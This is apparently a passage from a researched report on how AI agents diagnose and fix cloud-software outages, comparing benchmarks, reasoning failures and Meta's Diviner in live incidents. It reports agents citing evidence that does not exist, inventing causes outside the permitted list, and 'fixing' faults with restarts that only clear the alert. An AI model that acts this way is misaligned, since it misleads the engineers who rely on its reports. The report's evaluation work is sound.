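| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 75.6% | 78.9% | 85.6% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 57.8% | 64.4% | 74.4% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 74.4% | 84.1% | 87.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.2% | not run | 86.7% |

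MiMo's scores are low partly because it finished only 69 to 86 of the 90 cases, and an unfinished case counts as wrong.

Replacing Luna with the stronger Sol raised the accuracy of the SQL agent and Codex by 14 to 18 points, although both made fewer queries and looked at fewer components. Setting the same model to reason for longer made the agents look at more components and take 1.5 to 4 times as long, but raised accuracy by only 2 to 4 points. The agents still failed to recognise the true culprit after querying it in about as many cases as before.

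A stronger model is also more consistent. In three runs of the same 90 cases, Codex scored 62%, 69% and 76% with Luna, the cheaper model. About a third of the cases came out right in some runs and wrong in others, compared with 7% to 8% with Sol. An engineer would normally ask only once during an outage, so whether she got the right answer with Luna would depend a good deal on luck.

| Set-up | First-answer accuracy | Time per case | Cost per case |
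|---|---|---|---|
| Luna with Codex | 69% | 69 seconds | under 1 cent |
| Sol with the SQL agent | 86% | 45 seconds | 8 cents |
| DeepSeek Flash with Codex | 86% | 574 seconds | 5 cents |
| Sol with Codex, longer reasoning | 89% | 277 seconds | 26 cents |
| Astra with Codex, longer reasoning | 87% | 216 seconds | $1.32 |

All these costs are trivial compared with the cost of an engineer's time, so speed matters more. DeepSeek Flash and the SQL agent on Sol are equally accurate, but an engineer would wait nearly ten minutes for DeepSeek Flash and less than a minute for the SQL agent.

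The break-even rule gives a rough estimate of how much time 85% accuracy would save at the shop, where diagnosis took 40 minutes. Suppose prompting and checking take five minutes and a wrong lead wastes another ten. The average diagnosis would then take 5 + 0.15 × (40 + 10) = 12.5 minutes, and the 80-minute outage would shrink to about 53. With 50% accuracy, diagnosis would take 30 minutes and the outage would last 70. The time saved therefore depends on how close the agent's accuracy on the shop's own systems comes to its test score.

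### Finding the fault and also fixing it

SREGym, which Clark and colleagues built, has 90 problems on live systems. An agent first submits a written diagnosis, then repairs the system. A language model grades the submission on nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether the diagnosis names the component where the trouble began, and the pass mark is seven. The model agreed with a human expert on 95 of 100 sample diagnoses. Once the agent declares itself finished, a separate program checks that the fault is gone and that users' requests succeed.

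In half of the runs, the researchers added noise, meaning small disturbances unrelated to the fault, such as an unimportant program that crashes and restarts.

| Agent and model | Noise | Right diagnosis | Working fix | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | no | 72.6% | 75.6% | 60.7% |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | yes | 62.6% | 76.3% | 53.7% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | no | 70.0% | 63.7% | 53.3% |
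| Codex, GPT-5.4 | yes | 59.3% | 61.9% | 45.9% |
| Stratus, Sonnet 4.6 | no | 61.5% | 78.5% | 54.8% |
| Stratus, Sonnet 4.6 | yes | 51.5% | 61.1% | 39.6% |

Stratus is designed for this kind of work, and the other two are general coding agents. Noise, which production systems always have, lowered each one's diagnosis rate by about ten points.

Agents often fixed a failure they had misdiagnosed. In tests without noise, Claude Code fixed 84% of the problems it had diagnosed correctly and 54% of those it had not. Sometimes it applied the usual remedy for a familiar symptom, and sometimes it found that the failure remained and tried something else.

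A repair can also merely hide the fault, as the restart at the shop did. According to Clark and colleagues, a program that keeps restarting everything could "solve" 8 of the 18 repair problems in ITBench, an older benchmark from IBM, because restarting clears the alert even though the defect remains. SREGym's final check therefore covers the state of the system itself.

The agents did much worse on 13 problems of kinds that earlier benchmarks lacked, such as disk faults and overloads that sustain themselves after the trigger has passed. Without noise, Claude Code got both the diagnosis and the fix right in 28% of runs on these problems, compared with 61% on problems taken from older benchmarks. For Codex, the figures were 15% and 58%. Claude Code did better on the same 13 problems with noise, scoring 49%, which shows how much chance affects results on such a small set. Still, almost every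 agent did worse on these problems than on the older ones. In a total of six runs with occasional disk read failures, neither Stratus nor Claude Code proposed examining the disk.

### The 100% score

In October 2026 Cognition announced that its agent, Devin Oncall, had scored 100% on SREGym in an in-house test that counted only cases where both the diagnosis and the fix were right. *Introducing Devin Oncall* (Rachleff, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains further down that the test used SREGym-Lite, a selection that then had 17 of the full set's 90 faults.

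Devin Oncall's 100% score is plausible because it reached that score with two models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and a rival agent, CloudThinker, also scored 100% with Astra on the benchmark's public leaderboard. The best published score for an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 5, was 45%, so newer models probably account for much of the improvement.

Even so, 17 faults are too few to distinguish an excellent agent from a perfect one. An agent that handles 90% of such faults would get all 17 right in a single pass about one time in six (0.9¹⁷ = 0.17).

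The Lite faults are also fairly easy to diagnose. In *Jev-Driven SRE Diagnosis*, Su, Pial and colleagues (2026) tested a system without an agent on an earlier version that had 21 faults. An ordinary program collects evidence from the running application and compares it with the intended settings. A model called Jev, which can only choose from a list of options, then picks the most likely culprit and the best evidence.

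In one case, pods kept crashing because a faulty rule cut their memory limit from 256 MiB to 16 MiB as they started. The program found the mismatch and the rule that matched it before Jev made any choice. The system passed 80 of 105 diagnoses (76%), with a median time of 14.6 seconds. It made no repairs, so this score isn't comparable with Devin Oncall's 100%. But the result suggests that a company could catch many faults of this type by automatically comparing actual and intended settings.

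### One answer, different scores

Suppose an agent at the shop blames payment first and checkout second, when only payment is at fault. The score for this answer depends on the benchmark.

| Scoring rule | Mark for "payment, checkout" |
|---|---|
| First answer is a true cause (RCAtlas) | Right |
| At least one answer is a true cause (OpenRCA 2.0) | Right |
| Share of answers that are true causes, or zero if any is missing (ITBench-AA) | 50% |
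| Answers match the true causes exactly (OpenRCA 2.0) | Wrong |

*OpenRCA 2.0* (Fang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 leading models on 500 cases. On average, the agents named at least one true culprit in 76.0% of cases but exactly the right set in only 20.7%. The second figure seems to be low mostly because the agents left out true culprits or named extra ones. RCAtlas includes 12 of these cases, and the simple harnesses on mid-tier models named the culprit first in 72% to 74% of them.

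Fang and colleagues also checked the agent's explanations. They knew which fault they had injected, so they could trace its effects from service to service until they reached the users. In 61.5% of cases, the agent named a true cause and connected it to the symptom by a real path. In another 14.5%, or about one in five of the cases where it named a true cause, it did so without a correct explanation. Such answers are hard for an engineer to check, because the reasons given don't support them.

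The third rule in the table comes from Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026), a set of 59 recorded Kubernetes incidents based on ITBench. When ITBench-AA came out in May, Claude Opus 4.7 led with 47%, followed by GPT-5.5 with 46% and Qwen3.7 Max with 42%. These scores predate GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, the two models with which Devin Oncall reached 100% on SREGym-Lite.

As in RCAtlas, a longer search didn't produce better answers. GPT-5.5 took 31 steps per incident on average, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview took 83 and scored 30%. Agents that kept searching tended to name extra causes, including the tool the researchers had used to inject the fault. Naming the tool counts as a mistake, although in a sense it did cause the failure. The most accurate model was also the most expensive, at $5.38 per incident. Gemma 4, an open model, scored 37% at 14 cents per incident.

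First-answer accuracy is the best measure for an engineer who will undo one release, because she needs the right name at the top of the list. The stricter rules are more relevant if an agent acts by itself on everything it names, because each extra name is a healthy service that it might restart.

### How engineers compare

These benchmarks compare agents with one another, not with engineers. The best comparison with humans covers a smaller skill, reading metrics, which is where Google's engineers begin. *ARFBench* (Xie, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) has 750 multiple-choice questions about graphs from 63 real incidents at Datadog, a company that sells monitoring software. The questions ask, for example, whether a graph shows anything abnormal, when the trouble started, or which of two graphs changed first.

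| Who answered | Correct |
|---|---|
| Experts in monitoring (2 people) | 72.7% |
| Other time-series researchers (2 people) | 69.7% |
| Datadog's own experimental model | 63.9% |
| GPT-5 | 62.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 61.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54.8% |
| Random choice | 24.5% |

The ten-point gap between the experts and GPT-5 probably overstates the experts' lead, because they answered only 188 of the 750 questions. Xie and colleagues report that GPT-5 got 58 of those 188 wrong, so it got 69% right. The experts were about four points ahead on these questions, and with only two experts, that difference could easily be chance.

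The experts and GPT-5 often made different mistakes. GPT-5 correctly answered 11 of the 23 questions that both experts got wrong, and at least one expert correctly answered 46 of the 58 that GPT-5 got wrong. The researchers calculated that an expert and a model together could reach 87.2% if someone always picked the right answer when the two disagreed. An engineer in the middle of an outage won't always do that, so 87.2% is an upper limit.

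Datadog ran the study with its own data and staff, and didn't time anyone. The questions leave out logs, traces and the choice of which graph to open. Choosing the graph may be the hardest part of a real investigation.

### Why a test outage is easier than a real one

More than a third of the cases that Bi and colleagues screened for RCAtlas failed their checks, often because the fault left no visible trace or the system was already unhealthy beforehand. On-call engineers also get outages like these and can't discard them. If Codex had failed on every discarded case, its 77% score would fall to about 50%. This is a worst case, since the researchers dropped some cases only because the official answer was unreliable.

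RCAEval, a widely used dataset, supplies 27 of the 90 RCAtlas cases. Buljić (2026), in *Does Graph Structure Earn Its Place in Microservice Root-Cause Analysis?*, found that its injected faults are in only five services per system, although between 12 and 70 services emit telemetry. He built a ranking that uses no telemetry, only the names of the services at fault in other cases. The faulty service was among its top five 99.7% of the time.

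Buljić's score is the average of the success rates for the top one, two, three, four and five names. The blind ranking got 0.49 out of 1, a rule that picks the service with the largest deviation from normal got 0.80, and the best trained model in his comparison got 0.87. The model scored only 0.07 higher than the simple rule, so its score alone would make it seem to have learned more about outages than it did.

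The agents in RCAtlas had no earlier cases to learn the five names from and had to choose from the full list of components. But the simple harnesses did best on the RCAEval cases, scoring 80% to 94%. Without those cases, Codex would have scored about 72% instead of 77%, the SQL agent 64% instead of 73%, and one-shot 59% instead of 65%.

Many benchmarks reuse the same few demonstration applications, so agents may have the same advantage on them as on well-known codebases. Buljić measured the effect of familiarity on small models trained on RCAEval. When he tested a model without a map of the services on an application it had not trained on, its score fell from 0.86 to 0.67, while the simple deviation rule stayed at 0.80.

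Most datasets label only the component at fault. *A Multi-Dataset Benchmark for Evaluating LLM Agents in Microservice Failure Diagnosis* (2026) argues that such a label can't show whether an agent reasoned from the evidence or guessed the right keyword. The benchmark therefore also records how each fault spread and which evidence an agent should have consulted. In one of its datasets, agents earn points for covering that evidence as well as for naming the faulty component.

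Faults injected for a test are usually simple, with a known start time and a single cause. But Microsoft's mailbox outage of November 2026 began only when several conditions coincided. SREGym's compound failures are more like that outage, and the agents struggled with them.

Even Cognition, which has an interest in promoting its perfect score, limits the claim to contained systems. Rachleff and colleagues write that production investigations involve old, convoluted systems and enormous amounts of telemetry, and that agents there still stop at the first plausible cause until an engineer tells them to dig deeper.

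## Why do AI agents name the wrong cause?

Agents usually name the wrong cause because they mishandle evidence available to them. They blame a service that only shows the effects of a fault, or they accept one explanation before checking whether another fits better. Stronger models make fewer of these mistakes, but they still lack telemetry that nobody recorded and knowledge that only a company's own engineers have. In four studies from 2026, researchers examined the records of agents' investigations as well as scoring their answers.

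### Sixteen kinds of bad reasoning

In *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026) simplified the task to study the reasoning by itself. The model received alerts that ordinary programs had already picked out of the telemetry, all caused by a single fault, and a map of which components call each other and which machines they run on. It had to rank three explanations, each giving the faulty component, the type of fault and the path by which the trouble spread.

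The researchers ran 48,000 diagnoses with six open models on two demonstration systems, MicroSS and Online Boutique. In the simplest set-up, the model got all the information at once and answered in a single pass. In one agent set-up, it looked up one thing at a time and then chose the next. In the other, it wrote a plan first and then revised it. The table shows how often the first explanation named the right component, for the model with the best overall results and for the smallest one.

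| Model and way of working | MicroSS | Online Boutique |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 32B, single pass | 36% | 7% |
| Qwen 3 32B, one look-up at a time | 35% | 10% |
| Qwen 3 32B, plan first | 29% | 9% |
| Llama 3.2, single pass | 13% | 3% |
| Llama 3.2, one look-up at a time | 11% | 2% |
| Llama 3.2, plan first | 2% | 1% |
| Random guess | 10% | 2% |

No model's first explanation got both the component and the fault type right in more than 31% of cases on MicroSS or 3.5% on Online Boutique. Planning first took about 4.5 times as long as a single pass and was usually less accurate. These models are weak by current standards, and newer ones did far better in RCAtlas, so the list of mistakes is more useful than the accuracy figures.

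The researchers built that list by reading samples of the records and revising their categories over seven rounds. GPT-5 then labelled 3,073 records. Two researchers checked 30 of them, with an agreement score of 0.92 out of 1. *Grounded or Guessing?* (Riddell, 2026), a master's thesis on the same experiment, gives the share of runs with each mistake. The table lists ten of the 16 mistakes for agents that looked up one thing at a time. Most of the examples are adapted from the researchers' labelling guide.

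| Mistake | Share of runs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence too weak for the claim | 85% | Payment's processor use rose slightly, so payment must be at fault |
| Unsupported causal link | 73% | Blames a machine's disk for slowing a service that runs on another machine |
| Invented evidence | 44% | Cites a disk alert that doesn't exist |
| Arbitrary choice of evidence | 36% | Investigates one login server although another had the same alert earlier |
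| One copy blamed without reason | 29% | All copies of a service fail, but the agent blames the second |
| Metric misread | 28% | Takes falling memory use for a memory leak |
| Repetition without progress | 25% | Restates the same plan turn after turn |
| Anchoring on one explanation | 24% | Considers only memory, despite disk and network alerts |
| Wrong order of events | 23% | Blames a database save at 12:20 for a slowdown that began at 12:15 |
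| Belief kept after contrary evidence | 5% | Still blames the cache after a look-up shows it is healthy |

The mistakes that best predict a wrong answer are anchoring, repetition without progress, arbitrary choice of evidence and failure to update a belief, though they are not the most common. When one of these was present, the success rate was at least 15 percentage points lower, and a correct answer was at least 45% less likely. Weak evidence was slightly more common in successful runs. This is probably a side effect of the scoring, because the agent had to give three explanations even if it had settled on one. A padded third explanation could contain the mistake while another was correct.

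### Right causes named without proof

An agent can skip essential checks and still name the right cause. *Cloud-OpsBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens in 754 test outages with 57 types of fault. The researchers broke a running system, recorded its replies to a fixed set of diagnostic queries, and replayed those replies to each agent, so every agent faced the same outage but chose its own queries. An answer counted as right only if both the component and the type of fault were correct.

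Of the eleven models, GLM-5.1 scored highest on Online Boutique (78%), which has 11 microservices, and GPT-5 scored highest on TrainTicket (68%), which has 41. The researchers listed the facts needed to confirm each cause, about three per case, and accepted several ways of finding each fact. GPT-5 named the right cause without collecting all of these facts in 33.1% of Online Boutique cases and 29.4% of TrainTicket cases, which is nearly half of its right answers.

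The published scores also show how far an engineer could trust each kind of answer.

| GPT-5's investigation | Cause right | Cause wrong | Chance that the answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online Boutique, evidence complete | 35% | 4% | 90% |
| Online Boutique, evidence incomplete | 33% | 28% | 54% |
| TrainTicket, evidence complete | 39% | 2% | 96% |
| TrainTicket, evidence incomplete | 29% | 31% | 49% |

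GPT-5 was right about half the time when it lacked the full evidence. Weak models are more likely to be wrong even with complete evidence. Qwen3-14B collected everything it needed and still gave the wrong answer in 21.7% of Online Boutique cases.

The researchers read 100 correct answers from three models that had incomplete evidence. In 73 of them, the agent had stopped at a revealing error message without tracing it to its source. In 22, it had guessed among explanations that still fit the evidence. In the other five, it had confirmed the cause in a valid way that was not on the researchers' list.

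When an agent guesses the right cause without checking it, the engineer who must fix the fault may not know what to change. In one TrainTicket case, the login service couldn't reach its database at port 34001. The agent correctly blamed a wrong port number but never looked up the right one, 3306. The connection would also have been refused if the database had been down, and changing the port would not have fixed that. In an Online Boutique case, the product catalogue's response time rose from about 2 milliseconds to 4 seconds. The agent correctly blamed a delay in the code but never opened the code, which contained a three-second pause.

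The engineer can look up the missing facts herself, but that reduces the time saved. Suppose an agent is right 68% of the time, a search by hand takes 40 minutes, and a wrong lead wastes another ten. If the agent's evidence lets her check the answer in five minutes, the average diagnosis takes 5 + 0.32 × 50 = 21 minutes. If she has to gather the evidence herself and the check takes 15 minutes, the average is 31. The saving drops from 19 minutes to nine, although the agent is just as accurate.

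### How failed investigations unfold

Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fault Localization*, compared successful and failed investigations step by step. They ran ten combinations of agent and model on 500 test outages, producing 5,000 records. For each outage, they mapped the route the fault took from the faulty service to the alarm. This let them check whether each step stayed on that route, for the agents that queried the telemetry in a comparable way.

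Successful agents kept querying services on the route and used each result to choose the next query. Failed agents moved on and off the route, and more of their queries returned nothing. In one failed run, the agent reached the faulty service around its 37th step but didn't look at its metrics. It went back to recheck the symptom and then reported the affected service as the cause.

Failed investigations were also longer. With the model Qwen 3.5 Plus, the general research agent ThinkDepth.ai averaged 51 rounds of queries when it failed and 43 when it succeeded. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, it averaged 38 and 31, respectively. Hard outages probably need more rounds, so the extra length may only reflect their difficulty. Still, an engineer whose agent has been searching much longer than usual has reason to continue her own search.

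Even when agents got a case right, they often didn't work out how the fault had spread. The researchers scored the links between services that each agent reported, from 0 for none correct to 1 for a perfect map, and no combination averaged more than 0.67 on the cases it got right.

### Taking the loudest symptom for the cause

In *Why Do AI Agents Systematically Fail at Cloud Root Cause Analysis?*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) examined 1,675 investigations by five models, all using the same agent. In 39.9% of them, the agent mistook a symptom for the cause, typically by accepting the first anomaly it found without tracing it further.

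The service that logs the most errors is often not the faulty one. Callers log an error each time a request fails, and retries multiply those errors, while a service that has stopped receiving calls may log nothing. An agent that starts by counting errors will therefore notice the callers before the faulty service. On TrainTicket, agents blamed the services that reported database errors instead of the database those services shared.

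Agents can also mistake a service's usual noise for a sign of the outage. Lu and colleagues describe a test outage in which a disk fault on a storage machine slowed the services that depended on it. The agent blamed the advertising service, which was always noisy, and never looked at the storage machines. Suppose the advertising service logs 400 errors an hour on a normal day and 410 during the outage, while the average wait for the disk rises from 1 millisecond to 80. An agent that ranks suspects by number of errors would put the advertising service first, but one that ranks them by change from a healthy period would put the disk first.

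Comparing the data with a healthy period also reveals components that have stopped producing their usual output, as the inventory service did in the RCAtlas case. Lu and colleagues found that in 46 of the 104 failed runs with Qwen, the agent had taken silence or missing data as a sign of health.

### Taking a change that happened at the same time for the cause

At the online shop, payment's faulty release went out at 13:30, checkout's harmless one at 13:45, and the errors began at 14:00. An engineer or agent who looks for the last change before the errors will blame checkout's release.

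Timing alone is a weak clue in a company that releases often. If 20 teams each release twice in an eight-hour day, an average of five releases will occur in the hour before any alert. Usually no more than one of them is responsible, so on average at least four unrelated releases will also fit the timing.

Checking the order of events can rule out some suspects, such as the database save that started five minutes after the slowdown. Agents often do this. Only 11 of the 154 failed runs that Lu and colleagues labelled lacked a check that the proposed cause came before the symptom. But checkout's release also passes this check, because it came at 13:45 and the symptom began at 14:00. To rule it out, the agent has to find the first abnormal measurement instead of the first error. Payment's memory had been climbing since 13:30, before checkout's release.

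Other tests look for something that would differ if the change were innocent:

- **Mechanism:** Checkout's new code would need some way of filling payment's memory, such as sending it far more requests.
- **Comparison:** If a release has reached only half of the servers, the old half should still be healthy.
- **Reversal:** The trouble should end when someone undoes the change, and stay away. A brief recovery, like the one after the restart at the shop, is not enough.

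It is unclear how often agents make this mistake, because none of the four studies included a harmless release alongside the real fault. Fewer things change at once in their test systems than in a real company, so their results may understate the problem.

### Stopping at the first plausible story

An explanation can fit everything the agent has seen and still be wrong, because the same observations fit other explanations too. Suppose the shop's engineer is considering two equally likely causes, a memory leak in payment and a stuck connection to the card company. A drop in errors after a restart fits both equally well, so it doesn't help her choose between them. A memory graph that has climbed steadily since 13:30 might appear in 90% of leaks but only 10% of stuck connections, so seeing it would change the odds from even to 9 to 1 in favor of a leak. An agent that considers only one cause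 has no reason to prefer the memory graph to the drop in errors as evidence.

Wang and colleagues found that some agents inspected one abnormal service, settled on a cause and stopped. Others produced misleading evidence themselves. For example, agents sometimes used the wrong port number when testing whether a service accepted connections, and could then treat the failed connection as a symptom of the outage.

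Telling an agent to avoid these mistakes may not be enough. In tests on 70 cases, Kim and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 either a template requiring several hypotheses or a description of the common errors. The template made it search more widely, but with either prompt it kept misreading the data it found.

Lu and colleagues had more success with a tool called DiagGuard, which shows the agent what data exists before its first query, prompts it to audit its approach, and makes it reconcile its answer with the evidence before it finishes. Accuracy rose by 3.5 to 35.1 percentage points in all 14 combinations of agent, model and dataset that they tried. In the one set-up that they repeated five times, accuracy rose from 43.5% to 52.5% and the cost per incident rose from 9 to 16 cents. Agents using DiagGuard gathered more of the evidence they needed, but they misread measurements about as often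 as before.

### Which mistakes shrink with a stronger model

Lu and colleagues ran two models in the same agent on the same 500 outages. Replacing Qwen 3.5 Plus with Claude Sonnet 4.6 raised accuracy from 79.2% to 90.0%. They published each mistake's share of each model's failures, and the table shows these as numbers of runs.

| Mistake in a failed run | Qwen 3.5 Plus, 104 failures | Claude Sonnet 4.6, 50 failures |
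|---|---|---|
| No check whether similar services show the same signal | 26 | 1 |
| No look at the resources of a specific component | 66 | 17 |
| No comparison with a healthy period | 54 | 13 |
| Silence read as health | 46 | 15 |
| Early explanation kept despite contrary evidence | 36 | 14 |
| Loudest signal blamed | 34 | 21 |
| Measurement misread | 64 | 43 |
| Cause invented outside the permitted list | 21 | 41 |

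The stronger model, Sonnet, left out far fewer checks than Qwen. Its advantage in interpreting the results was smaller, and it invented causes more often. Many misreadings involved the direction of a call. For example, the checkout service's record of a three-second call includes the time it spent waiting for the payment service, so anyone who attributes the delay to checkout blames the wrong service. Sonnet was also better at following long chains. Qwen's accuracy fell from 86% when the fault was two steps from the alarm to 57% when it was five steps away, while Sonnet's fell only from 88% to 86%.

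Kim and colleagues blame the agent's design more than the model, because all five models they tested in the same agent misread data in at least two thirds of runs. But the models could share a weakness. The agent splits the work between one model that makes decisions and another that writes code, and each receives only a summary of what the other did. When the researchers gave each model the other's code and full output, communication errors fell by up to 15 percentage points. Completely correct answers remained rare, rising from none to two in 41 cases for GPT-5 mini.

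A stronger model also doesn't help much when the telemetry contains only faint clues. On TrainTicket, GPT-5 diagnosed 88% of the easy faults and 89% of the medium ones but none of the hard ones. The hard faults were slow or overloaded components and faulty networks, where every service could look healthy. The best model on the hard faults, Qwen3.5-Plus, diagnosed 29%. Even the hard cases contained the necessary evidence, because Wang and colleagues kept only cases in which an agent could find it. Some real outages have no such evidence. The best possible answer is then that the cause is unknown, but agents get no credit for that answer in these tests.

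Agents can also lack local knowledge. An agent can work out some of it from the data, such as that the advertising service is always noisy, but it won't know that payment slows down during the finance team's weekly report unless someone has written that down. Written guidance doesn't always help. Wang and colleagues gave three models runbooks distilled from earlier successful diagnoses. On Online Boutique, DeepSeek-V4-Flash improved from 76% to 82%, but Qwen3.5-27B fell from 70% to 63%. Similar symptoms can have different causes, so an agent may follow guidance for the wrong one.

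In 23.3% of the runs that Kim and colleagues examined, the agent looked at the wrong period, mostly because it got the data's time zone wrong. They suggest handling such details when preparing the data for the agent instead of explaining them in the prompt.

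## Are real outages resolved sooner when AI takes part?

Companies that use AI in live incidents report that those incidents end sooner, in several cases by 20% to 50%. In nearly all of these reports, people chose when to use the AI, so the incidents with and without it may have differed from the start. Google's A/B test, which assigned AI use at random, found a 10% reduction in time to mitigation. The most detailed account of a live system comes from Meta, whose agent Diviner has been used in several thousand incidents.

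### How Meta's Diviner investigates

*Diviner* (Ghosh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent for the infrastructure that ranks and recommends content at Meta. In one recurring kind of failure, the servers that run AI models suddenly reject requests and their programs keep crashing. The cause may be a faulty service that feeds the servers, test traffic, a new release or requests in the wrong format, and each needs different evidence to diagnose and a different fix.

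When an alert arrives, the investigation proceeds in these steps:

1. A lead agent works out which services have a problem and since when.
2. It looks up a workflow, which is a plan that the service's own engineers wrote for this kind of incident. A workflow links several skills, each with instructions for one check.
3. It searches summaries of past incidents for similar symptoms.
4. It hands each check to a separate worker agent, which gets one question, one skill and only the tools it needs. The workers run at the same time.
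5. It marks every hypothesis as supported, refuted or unresolved, and adds, reorders or drops checks as results arrive.
6. When it proposes a conclusion, a review agent compares the claims with the recorded evidence and turns any unsupported claim into a new question.

If time runs out, Diviner reports what it has ruled out and which check to run next. It only advises, and engineers choose the mitigation.

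Past incidents can only suggest a cause. The system stores each past incident's symptoms separately from its cause, so a search on symptoms can return incidents that looked alike but had different causes. At the online shop, a record of an old memory leak would prompt a worker to check payment's memory, but only that day's memory graph would count as evidence.

### Why a failed query is not evidence

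Suppose an agent at the shop searches the logs for memory warnings from the payment service between 13:30 and 14:10 and gets nothing back. That is evidence that payment didn't cause the outage if the search ran properly, but not if it timed out. An agent that treats both results as "no warnings" would rule out the service that caused the outage. Lu and colleagues found mistakes of this type in nearly half of one model's failed investigations.

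Diviner avoids the confusion by having ordinary program code, not the model, label the outcome of every query.

| Outcome of the query | What it can show |
|---|---|
| Data | Possible evidence, after a check that it covers the right service and period |
| Valid but empty result | Possible evidence against a cause, only for the service and period searched |
| Invalid request or denied access | Nothing; the agent corrects the request or reports the missing permission |
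| Timeout, overload or failure of the data store | Nothing; the failure stays on record |

The rule makes sense because a timeout is about equally likely whether or not payment is at fault, so it shouldn't change anyone's estimate. The rule matters more for agents than for people because agents send queries so fast that they can overload the monitoring systems. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that the labels don't stop an agent from asking the wrong question or misreading a valid answer.

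### How often Diviner is right, and how soon

After an incident ends, a language model scores Diviner's investigation against the cause that engineers established. Two experts independently scored a sample to check the model's scores. Diviner identified the exact cause in 45% of scored cases and gave a useful direction in 60%, which presumably includes the 45%.

At the shop, "payment's 13:30 release never discards stored results" would count as exact. "Payment is running out of memory" would probably count as a useful direction, because it would lead the engineer to the right service. "Checkout is failing" would get no credit. The scores cover only incidents with a reliable record of the cause, and incidents without one are probably harder than average.

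| Cause of the incident | Exact cause found | Useful direction |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure, hardware and network | 55% | 65% |
| Traffic, scaling and load | 42% | 65% |
| Slow responses | 41% | 55% |
| Too little capacity or quota | 40% | 55% |
| Code releases and defects | 40% | 54% |
| Publishing and updating AI models | 38% | 46% |
| Memory leaks and exhausted resources | 30% | 45% |
| Experiments on users | 25% | 36% |

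Diviner did best where telemetry shows the chain of causes directly. An agent needs a history of who was in which group, and when, to trace a problem to an experiment, and it needs detailed memory profiles to explain a memory leak. Ghosh and colleagues attribute the low scores partly to data that agents can't yet read, so a stronger model alone may not raise them much. The shop's memory leak would fall into one of the categories where Diviner did worse.

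In a recent set of about 100 incidents, half of the agent's investigations produced a first useful hypothesis within 7.0 minutes and 95% within 13.7 minutes. Half reached a final conclusion within about 15 minutes and 95% within about 24 minutes. At the shop, where the alert came at 14:10, a typical run would have produced a first hypothesis at 14:17 and a conclusion at 14:25. The engineer found the cause at 14:50. But an experienced engineer may diagnose a familiar failure before the agent does.

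To gain time, Meta now also starts Diviner on early alerts that are too uncertain to page a person. In matched incidents, the early run finished first 95% of the time, with a median lead of about half an hour, and 40% of the time it finished before the ordinary run would have started. If an early alert about payment's memory had started Diviner at 13:50, the shop's engineer could have had an answer when her pager went off. However, Diviner also runs on more alerts that turn out to be nothing.

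### What the 52% compares

In groups of teams whose experts wrote skills and workflows for their own services, incidents in which Diviner took part took about 52% less time to mitigate than other incidents (95% interval 45.7% to 57.9%). For teams without such skills and workflows, the reduction was between 0% and 10%. Engineers spent about 15% less effort before mitigation in assisted incidents (11% to 18%).

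The narrow intervals make chance an unlikely explanation, but they don't rule out others. Ghosh and colleagues describe the comparison as observational.

An incident counts as assisted if its record shows that Diviner ran. Engineers may call Diviner mainly when a workflow fits the symptoms, and incidents with a known pattern usually end sooner anyway, which would make Diviner look better than it is. But an engineer who fixes a problem in three minutes has no reason to call it, so the quickest incidents may end up in the unassisted group and make Diviner look worse.

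Other things changed at the same time. A team that writes down its procedures for an agent also documents them for its own engineers, and may notice gaps in its monitoring along the way. The researchers list the mix of incidents, staffing and monitoring as possible influences. The size of the effect also depends on the comparison. In a simpler comparison across a fixed set of several thousand incidents, the median resolution time was about 67% lower for assisted incidents than for the rest.

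Diviner's accuracy gives reason to suspect that something besides its answers helped shorten these incidents by 52%. At the shop, mitigation took 70 minutes, 40 of them spent on diagnosis. If the agent made diagnosis instant in 60% of outages and changed nothing in the others, it would save 24 minutes on average, or 34%. To save 52%, diagnosis would have to take up 87% of the time to mitigation (0.52/0.60). Two other things could explain part of the gap. Diagnosis may well take a larger share of the time at Meta than at the shop, and if the 52% refers to medians, a median can fall further than an average.

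Assisted incidents took 52% less time but only 15% less effort, so effort per hour of incident was about 1.8 times as high as in unassisted ones (0.85/0.48). Perhaps the agent's findings let several experts work in parallel, or perhaps assisted incidents attracted more people, who would have ended them sooner even without Diviner.

### What a randomized test would look like

Meta could run Diviner on every incident and let chance decide whether the engineers see its findings. The two groups would then contain similar incidents, and the hidden findings would still show how often the agent was right. A few details would decide whether the result could be trusted:

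- Every incident has to stay in the group that chance gave it, even if the engineer ignored the findings. Dropping those cases would bring selection back.
- The clock should stop when a measurement such as the error rate returns to normal, not when someone closes the ticket.
- Engineers could unlock hidden findings in the worst outages, as long as the incident still counted in its original group. Each unlocking would make the measured effect smaller.
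- Engineers who learn from the findings in one incident may do better in the next one without them, which would also hide part of the benefit. Randomizing whole teams avoids this but needs more data.

The number of incidents such a test needs depends on how much their lengths vary and how large the effect is. For an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, each group needs roughly

*n* = 15.7 · σ² / [ln(1 − *r*)]²

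incidents, where *r* is the share of time saved and σ is the spread of the logarithm of the times. Suppose σ is 1.5, which means that about two thirds of incidents last between 1/4.5 and 4.5 times the median. A 52% cut would then show up with about 66 incidents in each group, while a 10% cut like Google's would need about 3,200. Meta has enough incidents to test the large effect easily.

Meta would need a second test to explain why teams with written procedures gained so much more. It could randomly choose which teams are first to get help writing procedures, and give some teams the procedures without the agent.

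### Why accuracy is lower in live incidents

On the RCAtlas benchmark of test outages, a general coding agent named the faulty component first in 77% to 87% of cases, depending on the model. Diviner scored 45% on its main measure, which is stricter because it gives no credit for naming only the component. Diviner's 60% for useful direction is a closer comparison, and it is 17 to 27 points below the coding agent's results.

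The rest of the gap is probably because test outages are easier than real ones. For example, the cases are cleaner and the demonstration applications are familiar. RCAtlas also gives agents a list of components to choose from, but the cause at Meta may be an experiment or a newly published AI model, which wouldn't be on a list of services.

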